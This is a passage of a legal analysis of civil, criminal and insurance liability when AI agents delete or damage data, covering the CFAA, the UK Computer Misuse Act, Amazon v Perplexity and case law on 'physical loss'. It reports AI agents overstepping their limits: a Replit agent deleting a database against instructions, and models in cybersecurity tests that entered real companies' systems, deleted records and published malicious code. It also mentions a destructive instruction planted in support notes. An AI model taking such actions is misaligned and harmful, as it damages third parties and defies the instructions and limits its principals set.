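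In July 2025 the Law Commission announced a review of the 1987 Act, including its suitability for software and AI, and planned to consult in the second half of 2026. Any change would need legislation. In the meantime, a British firm that sells its agent in the EU faces stricter rules there than at home.

American states also impose strict liability for defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Under existing state law, a business that loses data gains little from strict liability, because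 the economic loss rule usually applies to those claims too.

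## Cybercrime law: authorisation, damage and intent

Property law and the EU's product liability rules give little help to businesses that lose data, but computer-crime statutes protect data directly. A prosecutor must show that someone interfered with a database without permission and with the required state of mind, but need not show that the database is property. The main US statute also lets victims sue for compensation.

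English prosecutors once had to charge data tampering as criminal damage. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a hacker had altered and deleted files on a network linking universities. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because he had rearranged the magnetic particles on the disks. By then Parliament had passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which created a separate offence for tampering with data. Under the Act, such tampering no longer counted as criminal damage unless it impaired the computer's physical condition.

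### The damage offences

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. Section 1030(a)(5), published in full on the US government's govinfo site, contains three damage offences. Paragraph (A) makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Paragraph (B) covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of causing harm. Paragraph (C) covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even if the person was careful. If the harm is serious enough, a first offender can get up to ten years in prison under (A) and five under (B), but at most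 one year under (C).

The CFAA defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", programs, systems or information. That covers overwriting and corruption as well as deletion, so an agent that puts wrong prices in a database causes damage even if it deletes nothing. Loss is a separate concept that covers a victim's reasonable costs, including those of responding, assessing the damage and restoring the data, plus income lost because the service was interrupted. Since restoration costs count as loss, an owner who recovers everything from a backup has probably still suffered damage.

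A victim of a CFAA offence can sue for compensation, normally if the loss to one or more people reaches $5,000 within a year. The $40,000 restoration bill and $60,000 of lost income in Case 1 would count towards this threshold, as would the $30,000 in Case 3. The threshold is easy to meet, but the victim must also prove an offence, which is hard. The CFAA also rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which most people would want to bring against the maker of an agent that went wrong.

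In the UK, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair data, programs or access to them or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough. Section 3ZA adds a more serious offence for causing or risking grave harm, for example to human welfare or the economy, but it also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

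The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), which the US, the UK and Germany have all joined, requires countries to criminalise the intentional damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression of computer data "without right". Countries may limit the offence to serious harm. Article 5 of EU Directive 2013/40 is similar but also covers making data inaccessible, and it lets member states exclude minor cases. Under section 303a of the German Criminal Code, anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses or alters data, or makes it unusable, faces up to two years in prison.

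| Provision | Permission that must be missing | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Permission to cause the damage | Intent |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Permission to access the computer | Recklessness |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Permission to access the computer | None, but the access must be intentional |
| UK section 3 | Permission for the act, and the person must know it is missing | Intent or recklessness |
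| Budapest Convention, Article 4 | A right to interfere with the data | Intent |
| Directive 2013/40, Article 5 | Permission from the owner or another right holder, or from national law | Intent |
| German section 303a | A right to dispose of the data | Intent, including acceptance of a possible result |

None of these provisions punishes someone who was merely careless with a system they had permission to use, so they don't cover most accidents with agents.

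### Permission to enter and permission to destroy

Van Buren v United States (2021) is the leading American case on authorised access. A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court held by six to three that he had not broken the CFAA. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the rule, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract or company policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

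The sergeant's case concerned the offence of obtaining information, which covers people who exceed their access as well as people who have none. Paragraphs (B) and (C) of the damage offences cover only access "without authorization", so an engineer with a valid login is unlikely to commit either offence, however recklessly they act once inside.

Paragraph (A) instead depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage, as the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in United States v Thomas (2017). Thomas managed computer systems at a software company in Texas. Angry that the company had dismissed a colleague, he deleted more than 600 files over a weekend, disabled the backups and resigned. The repairs cost the company more than $130,000. He argued that he had not acted without authorisation, since his job gave him full access and sometimes required him to delete files.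 The court upheld his conviction because nobody had given him permission to cause this damage.

International Airport Centers v Citrin (2006) had already reached a similar result on weaker reasoning. An employee who planned to compete with his employer ran a secure-erasure program on his work laptop before returning it, destroying files of which the employer had no other copies. The Seventh Circuit let the claim go ahead, reasoning that Citrin's disloyalty had ended his authority to use the laptop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this reasoning in LVRC v Brekka (2009). The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Van Buren, because it makes authority to access a computer depend on the user's motives. Thomas avoids this problem, because even if Citrin was free to use the laptop until he returned it, he probably had no permission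 to destroy those files.

Judge Posner, who wrote the Citrin opinion, also doubted whether every press of a delete key "transmits" a command within the meaning of the statute. An agent clearly transmits a command when it asks a hosting provider to delete a storage volume. If an agent deletes files on the laptop where it is running, a defendant could still argue that there was no transmission.

Authorisation in English law has always depended on the particular act. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act, an act is unauthorised if the person doing it, or causing it, neither controls the computer nor has consent to that act from someone who does. In DPP v Lennon (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer to overload its system. The court held that a company that accepts emails does not consent to emails sent only to disrupt it. The same applies to access.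 In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's access was unauthorised when she opened customer accounts that were not assigned to her, even though she was technically able to open any account.

### When a valid credential is not enough

In July 2025, a Replit agent whose access allowed it to delete a database did so after its user had told it not to change anything. Under the American rules, a claim based on unauthorised access would fail because the agent had been given that access. The user had forbidden the damage, however, so the argument in Thomas about unauthorised damage would apply if a human administrator had ignored the same instruction. Under the English rule, the owner's consent to an agent working on the application does not extend to an act that the owner has expressly prohibited. In both countries, a valid credential therefore goes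 a long way towards settling whether the access was authorised, but it does not settle whether the deletion was.

The PocketOS token is harder to classify because Crane had created it to manage web domains, and the agent used it to delete storage. If only technical barriers count, the token was authorised for everything Railway's system let it do. If stated limits also count, the answer depends on how a lawyer describes the limit. "Use this token only for domain work" sounds like a restriction on purpose, which does not count under Van Buren, whereas "this token is not for storage" sounds like a restriction on areas, which does. The distinction is thin, and a company would do much better to issue a token that cannot access storage than to rely on it.

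Using somebody else's credential is much stronger evidence that access was unauthorised. In United States v Nosal (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm used a current employee's login after the firm had withdrawn their own access, and the Ninth Circuit held that they had entered without authorisation. Suppose the booking company's agent finds a clinic's password in a support message and uses it to enter the clinic's own system. The clinic never gave the company the password for that purpose, and the person who typed it into the message may not have had authority to grant the company access.

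Authorisation concerns whether a person had permission, so a case often fails on this point before intent is considered. PocketOS owned the data, held the account and had set the agent to work, so nobody was trespassing against it unless the law treats the agent, or the firm behind it, as a separate intruder. A recent American case considered that possibility.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents could not use the Amazon store, and repeated this after Comet launched. Amazon could have blocked Comet's agent if the agent had identified itself, but Perplexity did not make it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA's offence of obtaining information and a similar Californian statute.

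In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) took the ruling to mean that a user's consent might not be enough if the site's owner has expressly withdrawn permission. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). It decided the case on access and did not rule on authorisation or the $5,000 threshold.

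The court began with the statute's word "whoever", which refers to people and organisations. However advanced it is, the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then asked whether Perplexity had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. The agent ran in a browser on the user's own machine, which sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The user, not Perplexity, therefore accessed Amazon, with the agent's help. The court added that judges should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

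The ruling is narrow, and did not decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control an agent closely enough to be the one entering the system, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called the ruling a better precedent than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's post, wondered what the ruling means for users and predicted disputes about how much a supplier must do before a court treats it as the one acting.

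Amazon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's new approach as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Whether a site owner can withdraw an agent's permission against the wishes of the agent's user therefore remains open under the CFAA.

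The decision suggests that a company running an agent on its own computers is the one that accesses whatever the agent enters. That helps the stranger in Case 3 against the booking company but makes a claim against the agent's supplier harder. However, the court interpreted "accesses", a word that paragraph (A) of the damage offences does not contain. Paragraph (A) covers a person who "causes the transmission" of a command, and a supplier whose servers choose the next command could be said to do that without ever entering the victim's system. That argument would still fail unless the supplier intended to cause damage.

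### Whose intent counts

Prosecutors cannot usefully charge the agent, so they need a person, or a company acting through one, who had the required state of mind. The main candidates are an attacker who hijacked the agent, the user who set it to work, and the developer who built it.

Liability is easiest to establish for the attacker. Someone who hid a destructive instruction in a company's support notes, as Kaya and colleagues did in their experiment, would knowingly send "information", which paragraph (A) covers alongside programs and commands, and would intend the damage. The agent's valid credentials would not matter, because the company never gave the attacker permission to destroy anything. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act leads to the same result, since doing an act includes causing one to be done.

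A user who starts an agent in good faith is much harder to convict. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* requires proof that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission and intentionally impaired the data without authorisation. A user who asks an agent to clear test data doesn't intend it to delete the production database, even if they know that agents sometimes make this mistake.

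A recklessness standard would cover more users. In R v G (2003), about two boys whose small fire spread to a shop, the House of Lords held that a person is reckless if they know of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it. An engineer who has read about the PocketOS deletion and still gives an agent full access with no backup may well be reckless in this sense. But recklessness alone is not enough for any of the crimes of reckless damage. Paragraph (B) also requires intentional access without authorisation, and the English offence requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. If the engineer's employer approved the use of the agent, neither requirement is met.

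The engineer's position changes if her employer has forbidden agents on the production system and she connects one anyway, aware that it might damage the data but hoping that it won't, and it deletes the database. In England she could be guilty under section 3, because she knowingly did an unauthorised act and was reckless about the result. In the US, paragraph (A) doesn't apply because she didn't intend the damage, and paragraph (B) probably doesn't apply because her own login was valid. In German law, intent includes recognising a possible result and accepting it. Someone who seriously trusts that no damage will occur is only careless, and section 303a does not cover carelessness. The same conduct could therefore be a serious crime in London but no crime in Texas or Berlin, though an English prosecutor might sensibly leave it to the employer to discipline her.

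Paragraph (C) requires no fault regarding the damage, and its closest precedent resembles a case about an AI agent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It copied itself far faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. In United States v Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the CFAA. The prosecution had to prove that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to harm them. A person who intends software to enter computers without authorisation therefore has no defence in the fact that it behaved worse than they expected.

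A developer who sells an agent to willing customers usually intends neither damage nor unauthorised entry. Repeated reports of deletions may make the developer reckless in the ordinary sense, but its customers have agreed to run the product, so there is no unauthorised access or act. Claimants may turn to state laws with broader wording, as Delta did with its computer trespass claim against CrowdStrike. California's statute applies to a person who knowingly accesses a computer system and without permission alters or deletes data, and it gives the owner a civil claim with no $5,000 threshold. Assembly Bill 316 would stop a developer sued under the California statute from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant would still have to prove knowledge.

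### Models that entered real companies' systems

Several AI companies have recently reported incidents very close to Case 3. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

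Anthropic's models were taking part in standard exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. In the incident most like Case 3, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model also broke into an outside company but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Two of the three organisations in the July report had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them,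 and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

These models had no permission from the companies they entered, and Opus 4.7's deletion of records was damage in the statutory sense. Even where nothing was deleted, the cost of investigating could count as loss. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could face CFAA liability when an autonomous agent misbehaved. On Anthropic's account the difficulty is intent, because its staff wanted the models to attack only a machine that existed for that purpose. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but apparently nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant these models to. A recital to the EU directive covers this kind of mistake by ruling out criminal liability where a person did not know that the access was unauthorised.

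The models' reasoning looks more incriminating. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In a human defendant's diary, that would be strong evidence of at least recklessness. Anthropic uses the word "recklessness" for a model's willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of its task, but this describes the model's behaviour and does not attribute a legal state of mind to anyone at the company. In July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the targets were part of the exercise, but in September it conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A court that treated a model's reasoning as proof of a mental state would have the same problem.

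The defence of ignorance is weaker in a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers presumably did not want it to. Now that the incident is public, it is easier to prove that anyone who runs such a test with an open connection knew of the risk, but this does not prove they knew that a particular intrusion was taking place.

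The office of US Representative Casar released a letter from members of Congress asking Anthropic about possible negligence and calling for hearings and a full investigation of the company's "culpability". The letter puts political pressure on Anthropic but does not start a prosecution. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue OpenAI. None of these accounts mentions a criminal charge over the incidents, so the argument about intent is still untested in court.

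### The three cases as crimes

The company in Case 1 could have forbidden the deletion, but it had itself given the agent access. It has no CFAA claim for its $100,000 loss, and it would struggle to show that the supplier had committed any offence. If an outsider had planted the instruction to delete, the company would have a claim against them but might be unable to find them. An employee who had used the agent in defiance of a ban could face prosecution in England.

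In Case 2, English and German law differ on who can permit the deletion of the clinics' records. Under English law it is the person responsible for the computer. That is the booking company, so the company can hardly act without its own consent, even when it destroys its customers' records. Under German law, the right to dispose of data normally belongs to whoever directly caused its storage, as the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg held in 2013. That could well be the clinic that entered the appointments, so a clinic could be the victim of a deletion under section 303a even though it owned none of the hardware. In practice the difference would matter only if someone at the company had deleted the records on purpose, because accidental deletion is not an offence under either law.

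Case 3 satisfies nearly every element of paragraph (C). The stranger gave no permission, the deletion counted as damage, and the restoration cost six times the civil threshold. If a court follows the Ninth Circuit in treating an agent as its user's tool, the company itself entered. Only the intention to enter is missing, since the engineers had set a test task and did not know where the agent had gone.

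That gap can close while the agent is running. Suppose a monitoring system warns an engineer at 10:00 that the agent is inside someone else's network, and she lets it continue because the task is nearly finished. If the agent deletes the stranger's files at 10:20, she can no longer say the access was unintended, and a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless about the damage. Switching off the warnings would not necessarily protect her. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that never thought to monitor its agent is in a better position under criminal law than one that watched and did nothing, but the lack of monitoring would count against it in a negligence claim.

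## Property and liability insurance: whether lost data is physical loss

A prosecution would not pay for restoring the database in Case 1, and the contract may cap a claim against the agent's supplier at a year's fees. The company's own insurance could be worth more, because an insurer may have to pay even if nobody did anything wrong. Many businesses have a property policy and a general liability policy but no policy written for computer losses. Whether these policies cover lost data usually depends on whether the loss counts as "direct physical loss of or damage to" property under the property policy, or as damage to "tangible property", or loss of its use, under the liability policy.

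Early fire policies covered a single cause of loss, and insurers later added others by name, such as wind and hail. Marine insurers instead covered all the risks of a voyage, and property insurers had adopted that approach by the middle of the twentieth century (Guerrero, 2024, *Another Planet Entertainment, LLC v. Vigilant Insurance Company*, California Supreme Court). An "all-risk" policy covers every cause of loss that it does not exclude, so a company need not show that its policy mentions AI agents. It must still show that the loss was physical, and judges have disagreed about what counts as physical, including in cases that don't involve computers. Johnson (2019), in *What Constitutes Physical Loss or Damage in a Property Insurance Policy*, sorts the American decisions into ten groups, including asbestos, mould, bad smells, lost warranties and stored data.

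American courts give ordinary words in a policy their ordinary meaning. If the wording can reasonably mean two things, they generally choose the meaning that favours the insured, because the insurer wrote the policy. Some businesses have argued that "physical" describes only "loss", so that any kind of "damage" is covered. The California Court of Appeal rejected this reading in *Ward Ins. v. Employers Ins* (2003), reasoning that an orphanage asking for used shirts, pants, dresses and shoes would be understood to want used shoes as well.

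### Power cuts and sabotage

The first published American decision on the subject was Home Indemnity v Hyplains Beef (1995). According to *Is Computer Data Tangible Property or Subject to Physical Loss or Damage*, an article from the insurance publisher IRMI, a beef-packing plant had bought a computer system to help control cutting and track inventory, and the system failed to retain the data. The owner claimed $2.5 million for lost income. The judge wondered whether data that was never properly stored could be lost, or had never come into existence. He did not have to decide, because the policy paid only if operations stopped, and the plant had only slowed down. The same question would arise if an AI agent discarded new bookings instead of saving them.

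American Guarantee v Ingram Micro (2000) was the first clear win for policyholders. A power cut in December 1998 wiped custom settings from the working memory of a computer distributor's machines. The insurer argued that the machines were undamaged, since they worked as before once technicians had re-entered the settings. The federal judge in Arizona disagreed, finding that physical damage "includes loss of access, loss of use and loss of functionality" (quoted in Samson's summary, *American Guarantee & Liability Insurance Co. v. Ingram Micro, Inc*). The judge pointed out that legislators already treated a computer as damaged when its data was unavailable or its software altered. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because computer-crime laws such as the CFAA define damage without using the word "physical", which makes them a poor guide to a contract that does.

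*Ingram Micro* was still influential. In *Southeast Mental Health Center*, a storm hit the Tennessee clinics of a non-profit mental health provider in July 2003. The power failed and the pharmacy computer lost its data. In 2006 the judge followed *Ingram Micro* and held that the corruption of the computer was direct physical loss or damage. The insurer also relied on exclusions (clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover) for power failure and computer malfunction. These were in the main property form, and it was unclear whether they applied to the separate form for lost income, so the judge interpreted the policy in the insured's favour.

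In NMS Services v Hartford (2003), a dismissed system administrator used hidden programs he had written while still employed to get back into the company's network and erase its files. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, saw "no question" that the company's computers had suffered damage. Judge Widener reasoned in a separate opinion that a computer stores information by rearranging the particles of a disk or tape, and that a meaningful sequence of magnetic impulses "cannot float in space."

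### A deleted database in California

Ward is the closest precedent for Case 1 because, unlike the losses above, it began with an honest mistake by someone using the system. On 9 November 1999, a firm that serviced its clients' insurance policies was updating its Oracle database when an operator accidentally pressed the delete key, and the firm lost its clients' records. It spent $53,586.83 restoring them and estimated its lost income and productivity at $209,442.80. The insurer paid $5,000 and refused to pay the rest.

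The judges used a dictionary that defined "physical" as having material existence and "tangible" as capable of being perceived, especially by touch. They reasoned that a database is organised information, which is neither physical nor tangible, even though the disk that stores it is both. The firm had lost a sequence of ones and zeros but no part of the disk, and it had not claimed for any hardware. They added that the policy covered only "risks of direct physical loss", and that a careless operator pressing keys did not present such a risk. An agent that sends a wrong command would be even less likely to present one, because it does not touch a keyboard.

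### America Online and the combination lock

The main liability case also dates from 2003. America Online (AOL), an internet provider, released version 5.0 of its access software in October 1999. Customers complained that it altered system files, blocked rival internet services, lost their data and crashed their computers. The courts combined 43 lawsuits, which AOL settled by setting up a $15.5 million fund. AOL wanted its liability insurer, St. Paul, to pay for its defence. A liability insurer must normally defend the insured if the complaint alleges anything that the policy might cover, even if the claim later fails. AOL lost by two judges to one despite this low threshold.

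Writing for the majority in *America Online, Incorporated v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance Company*, Niemeyer (2003) accepted that the magnetic material on a hard drive is tangible property but treated the data recorded on it as separate. He compared a computer without working software to a combination lock whose owner has forgotten the combination. The lock is useless until someone resets it, but it is not physically damaged.

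AOL also argued, as a fallback, that its customers had lost the use of their computers, which were tangible property. The policy covered loss of use, but its "impaired property" exclusion removed claims about property that was not physically damaged if the insured's own faulty product had caused the problem. Judge Traxler, dissenting, compared the altered drives to a car with a dented door. The car is damaged even though no metal is missing, it still drives and the dent can be repaired.

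The same appeals court had sided with the insured in NMS six months earlier. Love and Ketchen (2010), in *Physical Loss to Tangible Property*, found that American courts had generally treated lost data as physical loss under property policies but not as damage to tangible property under liability policies. They attributed the difference mostly to the added word "tangible" in the liability policies. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Niemeyer regarded "physical" and "tangible" as practically the same, and the Ward judges saw no reason to interpret the two kinds of policy differently.

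### Whether erasing data changes anything physical

The insured can argue that deleting data physically damages the machine that stored it. A hard drive holds a record as a pattern of magnetised regions, and a solid-state drive holds it as electric charges. Deleting the record changes that pattern, either immediately or when new data replaces it, and the machine can no longer produce tomorrow's appointments. The insured can compare this to Traxler's dented door, which is damaged even though no part is missing and a repair will restore it.

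An insurer can object that if changing the pattern on a disk counts as physical damage, then saving a file damages the disk. The insured can fairly answer that pressing steel into a car door also changes the metal's shape, and that a dent is damage because it leaves the car's owner worse off. But this answer makes damage depend on what the owner wanted from the machine, which brings the argument back to loss of function. A business that cannot use its property because of a government order has also lost function, and most courts do not consider that loss physical.

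The insurer argues that a disk whose database has been erased is in the same condition as one that has never held a database. Its capacity and speed are unchanged, and a technician restores the information from a surviving copy without repairing the disk. The insurer also argues that the word "physical" must exclude some losses. All stored data has a physical form, so if erasing it always counted as physical loss, the word would not limit coverage in a dispute about data.

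This argument is weaker for older kinds of record. If someone washes the ink out of an account book, most people would call the book damaged, although the paper is intact and can be written on again. The insurer can reply that the book has lost its ink while the disk has lost no material, but an ordinary buyer of insurance is unlikely to care much about that difference.

Both readings are reasonable, so the usual rule for ambiguous wording ought to favour the insured. The courts that sided with insurers avoided that rule by finding the wording unambiguous.

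### Policies that list data as covered property

A business has a stronger claim for lost data if its policy expressly covers data. In Lambrecht v State Farm (2003), a Texas case, a hacker's virus disabled a company's server and destroyed the information on it. The company's policy covered electronic media and the data stored on them. The court concluded that data must therefore be capable of physical loss, since the policy would otherwise cover something that could never happen.

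National Ink, an embroidery and screen-printing business in Maryland, had a policy with similar wording. In December 2016 an attacker locked its server and demanded a bitcoin, then asked for another after the business paid. A security company reinstalled the software, but the protective programs slowed the system, a dormant virus probably remained, and the business had to recreate its artwork. It asked its insurer, State Auto, to pay for a new computer system. In *National Ink And Stitch, LLC v. State Auto Insurance Companies*, federal judge Gallagher (2020) held that the business could recover on the basis of either the loss of functionality or the loss of the data itself. She found that the policy did not require a computer to stop working altogether before it counted as damaged. The policy also listed storage media under (a) and the data stored on them under (b), and she reasoned that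 (b) would have been unnecessary if the policy required damage to the media.

Ohio's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in EMOI v Owners in December 2022. EMOI provides appointment, records and billing software to medical offices, as the company in the invented cases does for vets. On 12 September 2019 a hacker encrypted its files, including the nightly backups, which were on a server connected to the same network. According to the appeal judgment, *EMOI Services, LLC v. Owners Insurance Company* (Epley, 2021), a recovery firm quoted about $55,000 but was not sure of success, so EMOI paid a ransom of about $35,000 in bitcoin. It recovered most of the files. EMOI had paid $161.91 for an endorsement (an added policy clause) covering physical loss of or damage to "media" up to $100,000. The insurer refused the claim the day it received it.

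The endorsement defined media as materials that record information, such as film, tape and disks, and stated that media "includes" software and data "contained on covered media". The appeals court ruled two to one for EMOI. Epley reasoned that another sentence already covered restoring information on damaged media, so the sentence about software would be pointless unless software could be damaged by itself. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in *EMOI Services, L.L.C. v. Owners Insurance Company* (Stewart, 2022). Stewart interpreted "covered media" as media with a physical existence, so the endorsement covered software only if the disk holding it was also damaged. Stewart wrote that software itself could not suffer physical loss because it has no physical existence.

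| Decision | How the policy listed data | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Lambrecht (Texas, 2003) | "data stored on such media" | Insured |
| Ward (California, 2003) | "[d]ata processing data and media" | Insurer |
| National Ink (Maryland, 2020) | "Data stored on such media" | Insured |
| EMOI (Ohio, 2022) | "computer software and reproduction of data contained on covered media" | Insurer |

National Ink's policy listed data as a separate item of covered property, whereas EMOI's mentioned software only within the definition of a physical object. This is the best explanation for the different results, but a weak one, because the wording in the table is so similar. Listing data separately is not always enough. In Ward, one of the policy's forms covered data by name, but the judges still required a physical loss because the form paid only for risks of physical loss. A business that wants data cover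 should therefore also check whether the policy removes the word "physical" from the clause on causes.

The facts of the two cases also differed. National Ink lost its artwork and its computers ran slower, and Judge Gallagher relied on both facts to find that the system was damaged. EMOI recovered most of its system, though the Ohio Supreme Court did not base its decision on that. If an AI agent deletes data that has no usable backup, the loss looks more like National Ink's.

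### Rulings since 2024

Businesses that had to close during the pandemic claimed on their property policies, which led to many lawsuits about the word "physical". In May 2024 California's Supreme Court interpreted the requirement of physical loss or damage for the first time, in a claim by Another Planet, a concert promoter that had lost more than $20 million. The court held that the property must undergo a "distinct, demonstrable, physical alteration". The alteration need not be visible to the naked eye, but it must injure or impair the property, and being unable to use the property as intended is not enough. The promoter argued that the virus bonded with surfaces at a microscopic level, but the court found this insufficient because the surfaces kept all the physical characteristics that mattered.

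Lost data fits this test somewhat better than the virus did, because erasure alters a disk in a way that instruments can detect, and the alteration itself causes the loss. But an insurer would answer that the disk can still store data, just as the concert halls could still hold concerts. The test also rules out the view in Ingram Micro that loss of use is enough. The promoter's claim did not involve data, so Ward remains the closest California authority.

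In December 2024, North Carolina's Supreme Court broke with the national trend and held that commercial property policies without a virus exclusion cover losses from shutdown orders, according to *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith*, a commentary by the law firm Houston Harbaugh. If losing the use of a building can be physical loss, a company in that state has a better argument that losing the use of a server is too.

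Simpson Thacher's *Fourth Circuit Affirms That Theft of Cryptocurrency Is Not a Direct Physical* (2024) describes a less successful claim on home insurance, by a Virginia homeowner whose cryptocurrency was stolen. The trial judge dismissed the claim because cryptocurrency "exists only virtually or digitally", and the appeals court agreed. The ruling does not settle the position of ordinary files, because they are stored on a particular device, but it suggests that the court that decided NMS would now be less sympathetic to claims for lost data.

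Policies outside the United States have sometimes used different wording. Adams (2003), writing for a Canadian law firm, contrasts the American decisions with the Switzerland Insurance case, where the policy covered damage to electronic equipment without requiring it to be "physical" or "tangible". He thought it impossible to know whether including those words would have changed the outcome.

The leading English dispute, Tektrol v International Insurance Co of Hanover (2005), was about an exclusion. Tektrol, which made energy-saving devices, kept several copies of its product's source code. A virus erased some of them, and burglars then stole the computers that held the rest. Tektrol's policy excluded the "erasure loss distortion or corruption" of information on computers. The Court of Appeal held that "loss" here meant loss by electronic means, not the theft of a whole computer, so the insurer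 had to pay. That reading is little help to someone whose data an AI agent deletes, because the agent erases it electronically.

### How insurers rewrote the standard forms

Many American insurers use forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an industry body. ISO changed its general liability form before courts had agreed on whether data is tangible property. Since the early 2000s, the form's definitions have stated that "electronic data is not tangible property". A separate exclusion removes coverage for damages arising from the loss or corruption of electronic data or from being unable to access it. Later editions make an exception for bodily injury.

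The exclusion matters because the definition alone does not bar claims that a software or data problem made a physical object unusable. In Eyeblaster v Federal Insurance (2010), a man alleged that an online advertising company's software had frozen his computer. The policy's definition of tangible property left out software and data, but a federal appeals court held that the insurer had to defend the claim because he alleged that he had lost the use of the computer itself. The exclusion bars most claims of this kind. In Home Depot v Steadfast (2025), hackers stole customers' card details from the retailer, and banks replaced the cards. Home Depot argued that the banks had lost the use of physical cards. A federal appeals court held that this loss arose from electronic data and that the exclusion applied.

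ISO also sells the missing cover as an optional form, which Love and Ketchen describe as paying what the insured owes for "loss of electronic data". They noted in 2010 that no court had yet interpreted the form.

The 2002 edition of ISO's main property form removed electronic data from the covered property, apparently in response to Ingram Micro, but added a small allowance for it. The 2007 edition pays up to $2,500 a year in total to replace or restore data. The 2012 edition keeps that limit unless the buyer arranges a higher one, and ISO's companion form for lost income has an allowance of the same size for interrupted computer operations. ISO's package policy for small businesses allows $10,000. Love and Ketchen add that some insurers have written their own clauses with much higher limits.

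Even the $2,500 allowance is hard to claim after an agent's mistake. Under an all-risk policy, it covers only losses from listed causes such as fire, windstorm and explosion, plus viruses and other harmful code "designed to damage or destroy" part of a system. A coding agent is not designed to do that, but an instruction that an outsider planted to make the agent delete data might qualify, so a policyholder has a better chance of recovering after an attack than after an accident.

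The form also excludes damage from "manipulation of a computer system (including electronic data) by any employee", or by anyone the insured has retained to design, install, modify, maintain or repair the system. An agent is not an employee, and it is doubtful whether software can be an entity that someone "retains". The company could argue that ISO was thinking of people and that any doubt should count against the insurer. The insurer could answer more simply that an employee manipulated the system by means of the agent. The Ninth Circuit treated an agent as its user's tool under the CFAA in Amazon v Perplexity, and the same approach here would bring most deletions by agents within the exclusion. If the supplier operates the agent on its own servers under a maintenance contract, the insurer could instead rely on the words about retained contractors.

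### Cases 1 and 2

Under the standard ISO property forms, the company in Case 1 could recover at most $5,000 of its $100,000 loss ($2,500 for restoring data and $2,500 for lost income). It will probably recover nothing, because a mistaken command is not one of the named causes.

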